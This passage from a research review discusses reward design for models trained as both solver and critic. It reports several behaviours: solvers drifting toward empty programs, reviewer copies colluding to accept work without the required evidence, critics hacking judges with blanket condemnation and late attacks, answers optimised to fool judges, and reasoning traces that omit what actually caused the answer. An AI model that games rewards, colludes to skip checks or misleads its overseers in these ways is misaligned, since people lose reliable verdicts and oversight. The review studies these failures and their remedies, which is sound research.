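An answer key removes the reward for approving wrong answers, but the solver can still make the grader's work too easy. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained one model both to write computer programs and to compare pairs of them. The grader gives each program in a pair a score, which the training program converts to a number v between 0 and 1. Test cases establish the truth, y, which is 1 if the program passes them all and 0 if it doesn't. The grader's reward for each program is

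1 − |v − y| if v is within 0.2 of y, and 0 otherwise

and the two rewards are averaged. The model's overall objective adds this reward, with a weight, to the solver's reward for passing the tests.

If the grader receives two empty programs, it can easily tell that both fail, give them the lowest score and earn the full reward. Singh and colleagues warn that the solver may then drift towards empty or obviously wrong programs, because they are the easiest to judge. On hard problems, the solver's own reward does little to prevent this. If all its attempts at a problem fail, they all have an advantage of zero, so serious attempts are not favoured over empty ones.

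Singh and colleagues block this loop by training the grader on a pair of programs only if at least one is correct. A group of empty programs therefore earns the grader no reward. If an empty program appears beside a correct one, it scores below the group's average and becomes less probable.

The cut-off at 0.2 helps prevent a different kind of collapse, in which the grader scores every program 0.5. Without the cut-off, a score of 0.5 earns half a point whether the program is right or wrong. A grader that can't yet tell right programs from wrong ones would earn the same on average by guessing 0 or 1, but less predictably, so it may settle on 0.5. With the cut-off, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, so the grader has to score closer to 0 or 1 to earn anything.

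The joint training worked well with both rules in place. Singh and colleagues gave every method eight outputs per problem. Ordinary training used all eight for solutions, while theirs used four for solutions and four for comparisons. Even without checking at test time, their model's accuracy was higher than with ordinary training, by 2.7 to 2.9 percentage points on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and by 8.7 points on another, CodeContests. The grader was most useful when it learned from fresh solutions. A version that trained on solutions collected in advance did worse on all three benchmarks.

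### A gate on the questions

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers pay too much attention to the reward and too little to the questions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both a proposer, which writes a short program and an input, and a solver, which predicts the output. Training can push these two roles toward agreement, as it can with a model and its critic, even though the proposer is not a critic.

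The solver's reward came in two versions. One compared its answer with the output from running the program. The other measured agreement among the solver's 16 attempts, so an answer that matched 12 of them, including itself, earned 12/16. The proposer earned more when the solver failed. An informed proposer's reward depended on the program's real output, while an uninformed proposer's reward depended on the output it had claimed.

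A *data gate* restricted the training pool to programs that ran without errors and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any readable program could enter the pool.

Pu and colleagues tried seven combinations on Python programs and on a tiny artificial language in which every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. The table shows the solver's accuracy after training. Before training, it was about 14% on Python and 53% on the artificial language.

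| Gate | Proposer | Solver's reward | Python (%) | Artificial language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Informed | Real output | 71 | 61 |
| On | Informed | Agreement | 67 | 63 |
| On | Uninformed | Agreement | 67 | 60 |
| Off | Informed | Real output | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | Uninformed | Real output | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | Informed | Agreement | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | Uninformed | Agreement | 0.7 | 18 |

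The solver learned almost as much Python from agreement among its attempts as from real outputs when the gate was on, but every Python run collapsed when it was off. In the two runs that rewarded agreement, the solver's attempts agreed almost completely within about 200 steps, but almost none were right.

Without the gate, runs that rewarded real outputs failed for a different reason. The proposer wrote Python programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed or other side effects, so the recorded answers were unreliable. In the artificial language, which doesn't allow such programs, the solver stayed near its starting accuracy. A reward based on real outputs was therefore enough to prevent collapse when every question had a definite answer, though it didn't clearly improve the solver. This qualifies Pu and colleagues' broader claim that no reward they tested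 can prevent collapse without a gate.

Oddly, with no gate and a reward for agreement, Python training collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer had access to real outputs. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the informed proposer writing cleaner, better-structured programs. The solver's attempts converge on one answer to these more quickly, and that agreement earns a reward even if the answer is wrong.

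This explanation is plausible but not settled. Pu and colleagues also argue that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous programs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that clean programs speed up the collapse. In the artificial language, the solver paired with the informed proposer ended at 38% accuracy, compared with 18% for the solver paired with the uninformed one. An informed proposer also did no harm when the gate was on.

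Pu and colleagues then let a fraction of the faulty Python programs through the gate, using the uninformed proposer and the reward for agreement. With 5% getting through, the gap between agreement and real accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new Python questions fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. That accuracy was still 65.1% with 20% getting through, but it fell to 0.4% with 40%. Average accuracy on a broader mix of tests was still 32.9%, slightly above its starting level, so that average alone would not have revealed the collapse.

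A drawback of the strict gate is that fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the pool late in training, and learning levelled off. Letting in faulty programs did not help. When Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let 5% through, accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% under a strict gate throughout. That is also much worse than when 5% got through from the start, so chance may have played a part.

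### Reviewers who stop checking

Collusion can also develop without any change to the weights. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang designed, in which two copies of a model work together for ten episodes. In each episode, each copy completes a task and then reviews the other's work. It may accept the work only after receiving a complete log of how the other copy did it. But the copies can exchange only about 1,000 characters, and a log usually has 3,000 to 17,000, so the rule requires them to reject everything.

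After each episode, the copies are told whether their verdicts matched the truth. Qwen3.6-27B gets about 87% of its tasks right, so a copy that follows the rule and rejects when the raw log is missing is repeatedly told it was wrong. Each copy writes private notes that it can read in later episodes. By the fourth episode, one copy had written, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and it began to accept. Across the ten episodes, both copies accepted without the log 65.0% of the time.

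A verdict earns 10 points if it matches the truth. If the other copy is right with probability p, accepting its work without reading it earns 10p points on average, and rejecting it without reading it earns 10(1 − p). At p = 0.87, accepting earns 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3.

A designer might try to fix this with an extra penalty, λ, for accepting wrong work. Suppose a verdict earns 1 point when it matches the truth and loses 1 when it doesn't, and accepting wrong work loses a further λ. The average rewards are then

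accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

Subtracting one from the other shows that accepting pays more whenever 2p is greater than (1 − p)(2 + λ), which is the same as

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

At p = 0.87, the right-hand side is 1.48 / 0.13, so the penalty has to be more than about 11.4 times the ordinary reward for the critic to do better by checking. As the solver improves, the critic gains more by approving without looking, and the threshold rises to 36 at p = 0.95 and 196 at p = 0.99.

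Luo and colleagues instead based the reward on whether the evidence had arrived. A program checks whether the log reached the reviewer word for word, and the verdict then earns:

| What the reviewer received | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Full log, work is right | +1 | −1 |
| Full log, work is wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No full log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting now beats accepting for every value of p. With the log, a correct verdict beats rejecting unseen work, so the reviewer also has a reason to obtain it. During training, the program compares each verdict with the verdict at the same point in other runs and credits each private note with the reward for the next verdict. The model still receives the old, misleading feedback, but that feedback no longer determines how its weights change.

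They trained the model on 192 interactions of six episodes each, then tested it on ten new sequences of tasks. Some tests used the original message limit, and others let copies send the full log.

| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes where both accept without the log, original limit | 65.0 | 1.0 |
| Verdicts that accept without the log, original limit | 72.5 | 5.5 |
| Verdicts that accept wrong work, both settings | 9.8 | 4.0 |
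| Tasks solved, both settings | 87.0 | 86.5 |

When the trained model was paired with an untrained copy, it accepted without the log in 8.5% of verdicts, while its partner did so in 69.0%, so its restraint did not depend on a partner that had learned the same habit. Among the ten models in Shi and colleagues' original study, the rate at which both copies accepted ranged from 14% to 85% on these sequences. Stronger models also colluded. Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks, did so in 82% of episodes.

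A reviewer can follow the rule without judging well. Under the original limit, a perfectly obedient reviewer rejects everything, so its verdicts are no more informative about the work than constant approval would be. The setting where the log can get through is a better test. In that setting, the trained model accepted 92.3% of the time after receiving a full log, about the same as before, and it relied on the full log more often. But the published averages imply that verdicts accepting wrong work fell only from about 9.1% to 7.5%. Most of the overall improvement in that measure came from the setting where the model rejects nearly everything.

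The experiment also shows that training a critic can damage a solver that shares its weights. After four updates, a model trained only to review solved 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 85.8% for the untrained model. When the program also rewarded it for solving its own tasks, it solved 86.7% and colluded less.

### Why opposed rewards remove the joint gain

The roles can gain by agreeing in these cases because raising one role's reward doesn't lower the other's. With a constant-sum reward, such as the split of r and 1 − r that Kenton and colleagues used, any increase for one role lowers the other's reward by the same amount. If the critic approves everything and the judge goes along with it, the solver gets 1 and the critic gets 0. The critic can then gain by objecting whenever an objection might change some of the judge's votes. This is consistent with their finding that the critic stopped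 conceding during training.

With shared weights, the program also has to apply each reward to the right text. Let S be the change in the solver's writing that would raise r, and C the change in the critic's writing that would raise r. If the program tried to increase the sum of the two rewards, the changes would cancel out:

(S + C) − (S + C) = 0

The method uses each role's reward to update only that role's text, which gives S − C. This changes the solver's text to raise r and the critic's text to lower it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) similarly distinguishes debaters with separate objectives from debaters that optimise together, and treats the latter as a single learner.

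A constant-sum reward only stops the roles from gaining together by colluding. If the judge believes a false objection, the critic gains what the solver loses and their rewards still add up to 1, but the reward goes to the wrong side. A constant-sum reward also can't help the critic find an error that comes from a misconception it shares with the solver.

Adding a reward that both roles can earn lets them gain jointly again. Suppose each also gets a bonus, b, when the critic accepts the answer. A critic that expects to win a quarter of the votes by objecting gives up 0.25 if it accepts, so it does better by accepting once b is more than 0.25. The solver benefits as well, and the total reward rises from 1 to 1 + 2b. Kenton and colleagues' penalties for bad formatting and excess length are less risky because each depends only on one role's own text. The length penalty can still favor conceding,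 because a detailed objection may exceed the word limit and a brief concession won't. Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws in early experiments, but those debates did no better than training without a critic.

Opposed rewards have no effect on a role that isn't trained on them. A solver can learn to get past a frozen critic just as it can a fixed judge, which may be why frozen critics didn't help in Kenton and colleagues' early experiments. Abbasloo and Cheng leave their critic untrained, and they name "trivial agreement" as the typical failure of such a design. Their reward would not correct it, because the solver earns the full return when the critic just agrees with a correct answer.

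### What each remedy requires

Most of these remedies guard against a critic that is too lenient, but pushing too hard the other way can produce one that invents faults. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) addresses this in a model that both writes and checks mathematical proofs. It describes a second check, called meta-verification, on whether the problems the verifier reports are real. With this check, the verifier can't do well just by finding fault with everything.

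| Remedy | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gold examples and a penalty on Yes votes (Dash and colleagues) | Responses with known labels | Small gains, and no long test |
| A right answer in every pair (Singh and colleagues) | Test cases or an answer key | No grading practice on problems the solver never gets right |
| A gate on questions (Pu and colleagues) | A program that can run each question and reject unclear ones | The supply of new questions runs low |
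| Rewards for evidence (Luo and colleagues) | A clear rule about evidence, a check that the agents can't alter, and an answer key in training | The reviewer has the evidence but misjudges it |
| Constant-sum rewards (Kenton and colleagues) | A separate judge, two roles that keep learning, and limits on the critic | The judge believes the wrong side |
| A second check on the critic (*DeepSeekMath-V2*) | A reliable way to tell real faults from invented ones | The second check makes the same mistakes |

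Where an answer key exists, the easiest protection is usually to score the critic's verdicts against it and keep trivial cases out of the critic's training. The gate is attractive for computer code because it needs only a machine that can run the programs, not someone to supply the right answers. Few other subjects have an equivalent.

When the task is writing essays or giving advice, no program can determine which answer is right. A designer could still collect gold examples from people, or use a constant-sum reward with a separate judge. Gold examples work only if people can label the work correctly, which gets harder as the model improves. A constant-sum reward needs no labels during training, but the result then depends entirely on the judge.

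## Do the roles learn to win over the grader instead of finding errors?

Constant-sum rewards stop the solver and critic from both gaining by agreeing with each other. The solver can still gain by convincing the judge that a wrong answer is right, and the critic can gain by getting the judge to reject a correct one.

### Wrong answers that look better

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured what a solver learns when it is trained with a judge but no critic. Zhou had a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer GSM8K problems without showing its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The same model judged its answers without an answer key, and DPO training favoured the ones it had accepted. Training raised the share of accepted answers from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

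Greater leniency in the self-grading model doesn't explain this result. Zhou also had the original judge, with its weights frozen, mark wrong answers from before and after training. The share it accepted rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. They also fooled judges from other model families. A panel of three judges that had to be unanimous accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after.

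The judge can overstate the solver's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so a more accurate solver leaves less room for overstatement. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, it started at 84% accuracy, and after training the gap between the judge's pass rate and the solver's true accuracy was only 8.6 points.

Zhou's fix is to make the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the solver's. With this rule, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou only told it to recompute the answer. A judge that commits first accepts a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake, so its rate of false approvals can't exceed its own error rate.

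This works well on school arithmetic, which the judge can do. But a judge that accepts only answers matching its own will reject a right answer whenever it gets the problem wrong. It therefore can't teach a solver much that the judge doesn't already know, which is a problem because debate is meant for solvers that are better than their judges.

### A critic that learned to condemn everything

Around the same time as Kenton and colleagues, another team trained debaters with reinforcement learning and found much more judge hacking by the critic. One policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, played both the solver (the "proposer") and the critic on the harder problems in MATH. In the short version of the game, called Propose-Critique-Decide, the solver writes a solution, the critic responds, and the judge decides. The long version adds a rebuttal from the solver and a closing statement from the critic.

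The team compared these debate games with training in which an answer key set the reward and with consultancy, in which a judge read only the solver's case. Neither method had a critic. With a weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, the answer key gave the best accuracy on new problems and consultancy the worst, with both debate games in between. With the original Qwen model as the judge, all four methods did about equally well. That judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

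The judge got worse as the solver improved. In the long game with the weak judge, verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge declined in the same way, but more slowly.

The transcripts show two strategies behind this. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, calling it incomplete or "not sufficient as a proof", whether or not it had found a mistake. In the long game, it also learned to approve the solution at first and attack it in the closing statement. The solver gives its rebuttal between those two turns, so it had no objection to answer then and could not reply to the later attack.

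The team blames two features of the game. The critic gets more reward for persuading the judge that the solution is wrong but no matching reward for honesty, and it always speaks last. Possible fixes include penalizing the critic when the solver can show that a critique is unfounded, and having both sides write their closing statements at the same time. The team does not know whether such changes would solve the problem or only lead to subtler tricks.

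### How a solver can improve under a worsening judge

The solver kept learning from a judge that was wrong more and more often because the solver's training depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions, not on how many verdicts are correct. The invented figures below illustrate this for a solver that is right 80% of the time.

| | Mild critic | Harsh critic |
|---|---|---|
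| Right solutions accepted | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 30% | 5% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 86% | 43% |
| Solver's average gain from being right | 0.60 | 0.25 |

With the harsh critic, the judge is wrong more than half the time, but a right solution still scores 0.25 higher on average than a wrong one. The last row is Youden's index, which would fall to zero if the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything.

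The team calls its results "signs of life", and the evidence is thin. The published curves come from a single random seed and one set of mathematics problems. The researchers worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, and they did not test the effect of a note about seeking the truth that they included in the debaters' prompts. They also did not compare the trained critic with an untrained one, so they can't say whether training the critic helped the solver.

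### Why the two debate experiments differ

Kenton and colleagues' judge stayed reliable for much longer, although their game was similar. The two experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | Qwen debaters | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Harder part of MATH | Similar to AIME |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the original Qwen model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Limit on the critic's message | 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
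| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or solver when there is a rebuttal |
| Solver's accuracy | Rose | Rose, then held steady |
| Judge's reliability | Fell | Held steady for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems. They think the Qwen model had already nearly mastered MATH, so the other team had to limit it to short responses to leave room for improvement. Easy problems also give a critic fewer errors to find. If 90 of 100 solutions are right, the critic can win honestly on only 10. On the other 90, it can gain votes only by misleading the judge, and training makes critiques that do so more likely. Kenton and colleagues' solver was right about three quarters of the time, so their critic faced somewhat less pressure to mislead.

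The evidence is strongest for length, because the solver's accuracy collapsed in Kenton and colleagues' early runs, which had no limit on the critic's words. The Qwen critic could write several hundred words per message, enough for a forceful attack.

Having the last word does not fully explain the critic's success, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, where the judge still performed well. The order matters more in the longer games. Kenton and colleagues added a turn for the solver, which helped their weakened judge, while the Qwen team also gave the critic a closing statement, which made the late attack possible. In both experiments, the critic could also read the solution before choosing its attack, while the solver had to prepare for any attack in advance.

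The judges differed too, but a weak judge can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also misled the stronger Qwen judge. Neither team changed these conditions one at a time on the other's models and problems, so each condition's contribution to the difference is unknown.

The two teams' conclusions are closer than their descriptions suggest. In both experiments, debate made the solver more accurate than a weak judge alone did, and the critic used emphatic language to sway the judge. Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that sometimes lies because they keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who must argue the case whatever the facts. Their position is reasonable if only the solver's answer will be used, but it is a poor one for a company that wants the trained critic to review code, since the critic will have learned to object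 to good code as well as bad.

### Best-of-N as a stand-in for training

Training debaters is expensive, and a single run mixes the effects of the solver's learning with those of the critic's. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, separated the two without changing any weights. It used best-of-N, which draws N outputs and keeps the one the judge rates highest. A larger N selects more strongly for winning.

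The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. The judge, a smaller Qwen model, read each pair and gave the probability that the solution was right. If an answer ranks r-th from the bottom of a pool of size N, then the chance that it comes out on top when n answers are drawn with replacement is

(r / N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) / N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws ranks higher, and the second is the chance that all of them rank lower. The judge's favourite in a pool of 50 has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10.

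The critic's selection works in reverse, favouring critiques that lower the judge's score. The program first measures how well each solution holds up against its critiques, then uses that to select among solutions. Raising n strengthens the selection on the solver, and raising m does the same for the critic. The researchers varied n and m separately on 28 questions from LiveCodeBench, ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles in which the model infers a rule from examples) and miniF2F (mathematical statements to prove in the proof-checking language Lean).

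With no critic, stronger selection on LiveCodeBench raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy, a small-scale example of judge hacking. On ARC-AGI-1, the judge's decisions were a better guide to correctness, and selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic restored most of the lost accuracy on LiveCodeBench and also helped on the Lean problems. A rebuttal from the solver raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but lowered it on Lean.

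Longer transcripts could help just by containing more reasoning, so the researchers also gave the solver as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but the extra thinking did better on the Lean problems.

### Does the critic need to get better at winning?

Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference to the solver's accuracy. On most questions, an ordinary critique did as well as the best of ten. This result challenges the case for opposed rewards, since a designer could avoid the critic's reward hacking by leaving the critic untrained.

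A follow-up analysis by Arcadia Alignment suggests a reason. Extra critiques help by averaging out noise in the judge's score and by finding the strongest attack. Averaging had a large effect, but finding the strongest attack had little effect except on LiveCodeBench with a rebuttal. Even the unoptimised critic in the main experiment benefited from averaging, because the program scored each solution over all 50 of its critiques. A solver in training usually faces far fewer critiques, so the experiment may make an untrained critic look better than it would be in practice.

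The null result is also uncertain. The estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger, and the researchers say they can't tell whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. Best-of-N only chooses among critiques the model already writes, so it can't produce a habit that builds up over many questions, such as the Qwen critic's blanket condemnation. The critics also wrote without hidden reasoning, so they often raised several false objections before finding a real one, which may have made the judge distrust them.

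Frozen critics did not help in Kenton and colleagues' early training runs, where the solver could learn to get past them. Arcadia's solver did not learn between questions, so a frozen critic could not become outdated.

Arcadia includes an example of a winning critique. A walker starts at the centre of a star-shaped network with N arms of M points each and moves at random between neighbouring points. The program has to calculate the average number of steps the walker needs to visit every point. The solver had guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1) from a single example.

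With two arms of one point each, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6 but called the match accidental, and left the judge 59% in favour of the solution. A strong critique calculated 4, called the formula wrong, and reduced the judge's support to zero.

The formula is wrong, but the correct value is 5. The walker reaches one of the two points in one step. Each attempt to reach the other takes two steps and succeeds half the time, so it takes two attempts on average, and 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Arcadia counts the strong critique as a successful counterexample, and the formula does fail on that input. But the critique's calculation is also wrong, and a judge that answers in one word was unlikely to detect the error.

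### A judge that checks and a judge that listens

How the judge uses a critique determines whether the critic informs or merely persuades. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without training, using five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The critic was free to agree with the solver.

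In three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. The judge accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the other two pairs, the critic did not change the score. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and it made the judge less likely to check the solution. These judges summarised the critique instead of testing whether it was correct.

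Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, and the successful pairs were also the most capable ones. Still, a designer can easily measure their two conditions before an expensive training run by testing whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and whether the judge still checks the solution after reading a critique.

### Paying only for flaws that exist

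A more direct remedy is to check the objection itself. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic names one specific flaw, and an outside checker decides whether it is real. When the solver writes a short biography, for example, the critic picks the fact most likely to be false, and a program compares it with Wikipedia. If the fact is false, the critic earns 1 and the solver 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. The rewards are opposed, as in debate, but the critic earns nothing for an invented flaw, however forcefully it is worded.

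Wu and colleagues started both roles from the same model and then trained them separately. In eight-sentence biographies from an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact during training reached 86.7% and took 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for the method that uses a critic to look for the weakest point.

Wu and colleagues also found that trained critics worked better than fixed ones, unlike Arcadia's optimised critics. The difference in reward may explain this. Optimising a critic against a fallible judge rewards whatever sways the judge, while a reliable checker rewards finding real errors. But someone has to supply that checker. Looking up Wikipedia can confirm a date of birth, and running a test case can check code, but neither method can show whether a step in a proof follows from the one before.

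### The right score for invented reasons

*DeepSeekMath-V2* describes a way to check objections to proofs, where no such program exists. Its critic (the "verifier") reads a proof, lists any problems and gives a score, s′. The score is 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs on the same scale, and the critic's reward was at first

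R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where s is the mathematicians' score and R_format is 1 if the response has the required form.

This reward depends only on the critic's score, not on the reasons given for it. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it divides by a quantity that may be zero. A critic that misses this error, invents a different one and gives a score of 0 earns the full reward. The critic doesn't have to convince a judge that the invented error is real, because its score matches the answer key.

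DeepSeek's researchers therefore trained a second grader for *meta-verification*. It reads the proof and the critic's analysis, and assesses whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. Mathematicians had rated a sample of analyses, which gave it examples to learn from. The critic's reward became

R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

where R_meta is the rating of the analysis, between 0 and 1. Because the program multiplies the terms, a critic with the right score and wholly invented reasons now earns nothing.

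The average rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. This suggests the critic learned to give better reasons. But the ratings came from the same meta-verifier whose ratings the critic was trained to raise, so some of the increase could come from learning what that meta-verifier rates highly. Mathematicians' ratings of analyses from before and after this training would have been stronger evidence.

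In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that models often reject invalid proofs without giving a sound reason. They gave current models 888 model-written proofs and compared both their verdicts and their reasons with experts' analyses. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when it also had to give a sound reason. The average drop across all the models was 12.3 points. The grader that checked the reasons could compare them with the experts' analyses, and it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has a harder task because it has to judge whether a reported problem is real without an expert's analysis.

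### Rewarding a solver for admitting its mistakes

*DeepSeekMath-V2* also describes a solver that has to criticise its own work. When DeepSeek's researchers asked an earlier version to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. They therefore trained the solver to write a proof followed by an honest assessment, with the reward

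R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Y is the critic's score for the proof. R_Z is the reward for the solver's self-assessment. It depends on how close the solver's own score is to the critic's and on the meta-verifier's rating of the solver's reasons. The table assumes that the format is right and that an accurate self-assessment has sound reasons.

| Critic's score for the proof | Solver's score for itself | Reward |
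|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A solver with a bad proof scores higher if its self-assessment reports the flaws than if it claims the proof is correct. Deliberately writing bad proofs and reporting their flaws doesn't raise its score, because a good proof earns at least 0.76 even with a useless self-assessment. The solver scores highest by finding the problems, fixing them and then assessing the result accurately.

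The solver could still learn to write proofs that fool the critic, so the researchers kept retraining the critic on the solver's new proofs. To label these without mathematicians, they used a program that had the critic analyse each proof many times and checked the problems it reported using meta-verification. If this confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a real problem, the proof received a 1. The program discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

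In each round, the researchers trained the critic first, then trained the solver starting from the critic's weights. The next critic started from a model that combined both skills. The final model plays both roles and uses them together on hard problems. It writes 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revises the best proofs based on the issues found. It repeats this up to 16 times or until a proof passes all 64 checks.

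With this much computation, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs, so the model did more than satisfy its own critic. When it failed to solve a problem completely, it usually identified the real gaps in its proof. The researchers did not train a comparable solver without meta-verification, so the results show that the whole system works but not how much meta-verification contributed.

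The critic in this system is rewarded for an accurate score and real reasons, and never gains from the solver's failure. It therefore lacks the Qwen critic's incentive to condemn good work. But the method began with mathematicians who could grade both proofs and critiques, and it assumes that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. That is plausible for a proof, where a critic can point to a line, but less clear for an essay or a piece of advice, where people may disagree about whether something is a flaw.

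## Does the written argument show what decided the answer?

When a critic names a flaw and the model then changes its answer, the criticism may not be the reason for the change. The network might have changed the answer anyway, or for a reason that appears nowhere in the text. Anyone who reads role segments to find out how a model reached its answer could therefore be misled.

What a critique can change depends on the method. Kenton and colleagues fix the solver's answer before the critic writes, so the critique can change the judge's verdict but not the answer. In Zhao and colleagues' method, a "No" from the critic always leads to another attempt, so the critic's verdict has an effect by design, though the explanation before it may not. In a free-form trace, the final answer need not depend on any particular voice.

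### Editing the critic's segment

The most direct test is to change what the critic wrote. The experimenter keeps the question and the solver's segment, edits the critic's segment, and lets the model continue from there. Because sampling is random, each version needs many continuations. The effect of the critic's segment on an answer y is

P(y | q, s, c) − P(y | q, s, c′)

where q is the question, s is the solver's segment, c is the critic's original segment and c′ is the edited one. Three edits are useful:

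- Deleting the segment shows whether the model reaches the same answer without it.
- Replacing it with a critique of another problem, of similar length, shows whether its content matters.
- Reversing it, so that an objection becomes an approval or an approval becomes an objection, shows whether the answer follows the verdict.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the solver's draft answer is 398. The critic writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which makes 408. The final answer is 408. The table shows hypothetical results for two models that both produced this trace.

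| Critic's segment | Model A answers 408 | Model B answers 408 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 95% |
| Deleted | 20% | 94% |
| Replaced with a critique of another problem | 25% | 93% |
| Reversed, to approve 398 | 5% | 92% |

Model A's answer depends on the critique, since deleting it lowers the chance that the model answers 408 by 75 percentage points. Model B corrects the mistake with or without the critique. A reader who saw only the original traces could not tell the two models apart.

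A changed answer doesn't prove that Model A followed the critic's reasoning, because it may have just copied 408 from the objection. To check, the experimenter could keep the objection but change its result to 418. If the model then answers 418, it is copying, and if it still answers 408, the objection probably prompted it to recalculate. An edited trace may also contain text that the model would never write, and the unusual text could itself change the answer.

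An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because Model B might write a new critique after the experimenter deletes the old one. Its answer would then still depend on a written argument. The experimenter can rule this out by making the model answer immediately after the edit. If it still says 408, the written critique was unnecessary, though it could still be correct and come from the same internal calculation as the answer. If the critic merely approved a draft that the model was going to keep, deleting the approval will rarely change the answer, so the experimenter has to change it to a rejection.

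The test also can't reveal a cause that the trace leaves out. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when a hint had influenced its answer, mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. The experimenter has to edit the hint in the question to detect that kind of influence.

Some earlier experiments come close to this test. Abbasloo and Cheng set different challengers against the same first answer, which in effect replaced the critic's text, but those critiques came from separate contexts. Kim and colleagues changed activations inside a single trace by steering a feature, so they tested that feature of the network and not any particular written objection.

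### Two measures of a reasoning trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used a related test on whole traces. They cut a trace short at each token and measured how likely the model was to give its final answer from that point. Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is

CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

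Here p_k is the probability of the final answer after the first k tokens of the trace, and p_T is its probability after the whole trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more.

If the answer's probability is 90% throughout the trace, CIR is 0 and the trace made no difference. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the trace and 90% for the second, CIR is about 0.27, using base-2 logarithms. If the rise to 90% comes only in the last tenth, CIR is about 0.48.

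The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), is meant to test whether a reader can follow the trace without seeing the question. A program removes the final answer from the trace, and a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, tries to work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if its two answers match and 0 if they don't. A low score means that the trace is too vague to follow without the question. A high score is weaker evidence that the reasoning is complete, because a trace can leave out steps and still point to one answer. SR also doesn't measure whether GPT-4o-mini's answers match the one removed from the trace.

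The two measures can disagree. A model might write a clear solution after its answer is effectively fixed, which gives a high SR and a low CIR. Its answer might also depend on notes that nobody else can follow, which gives a low SR and a high CIR.

### What training on answers did to the traces

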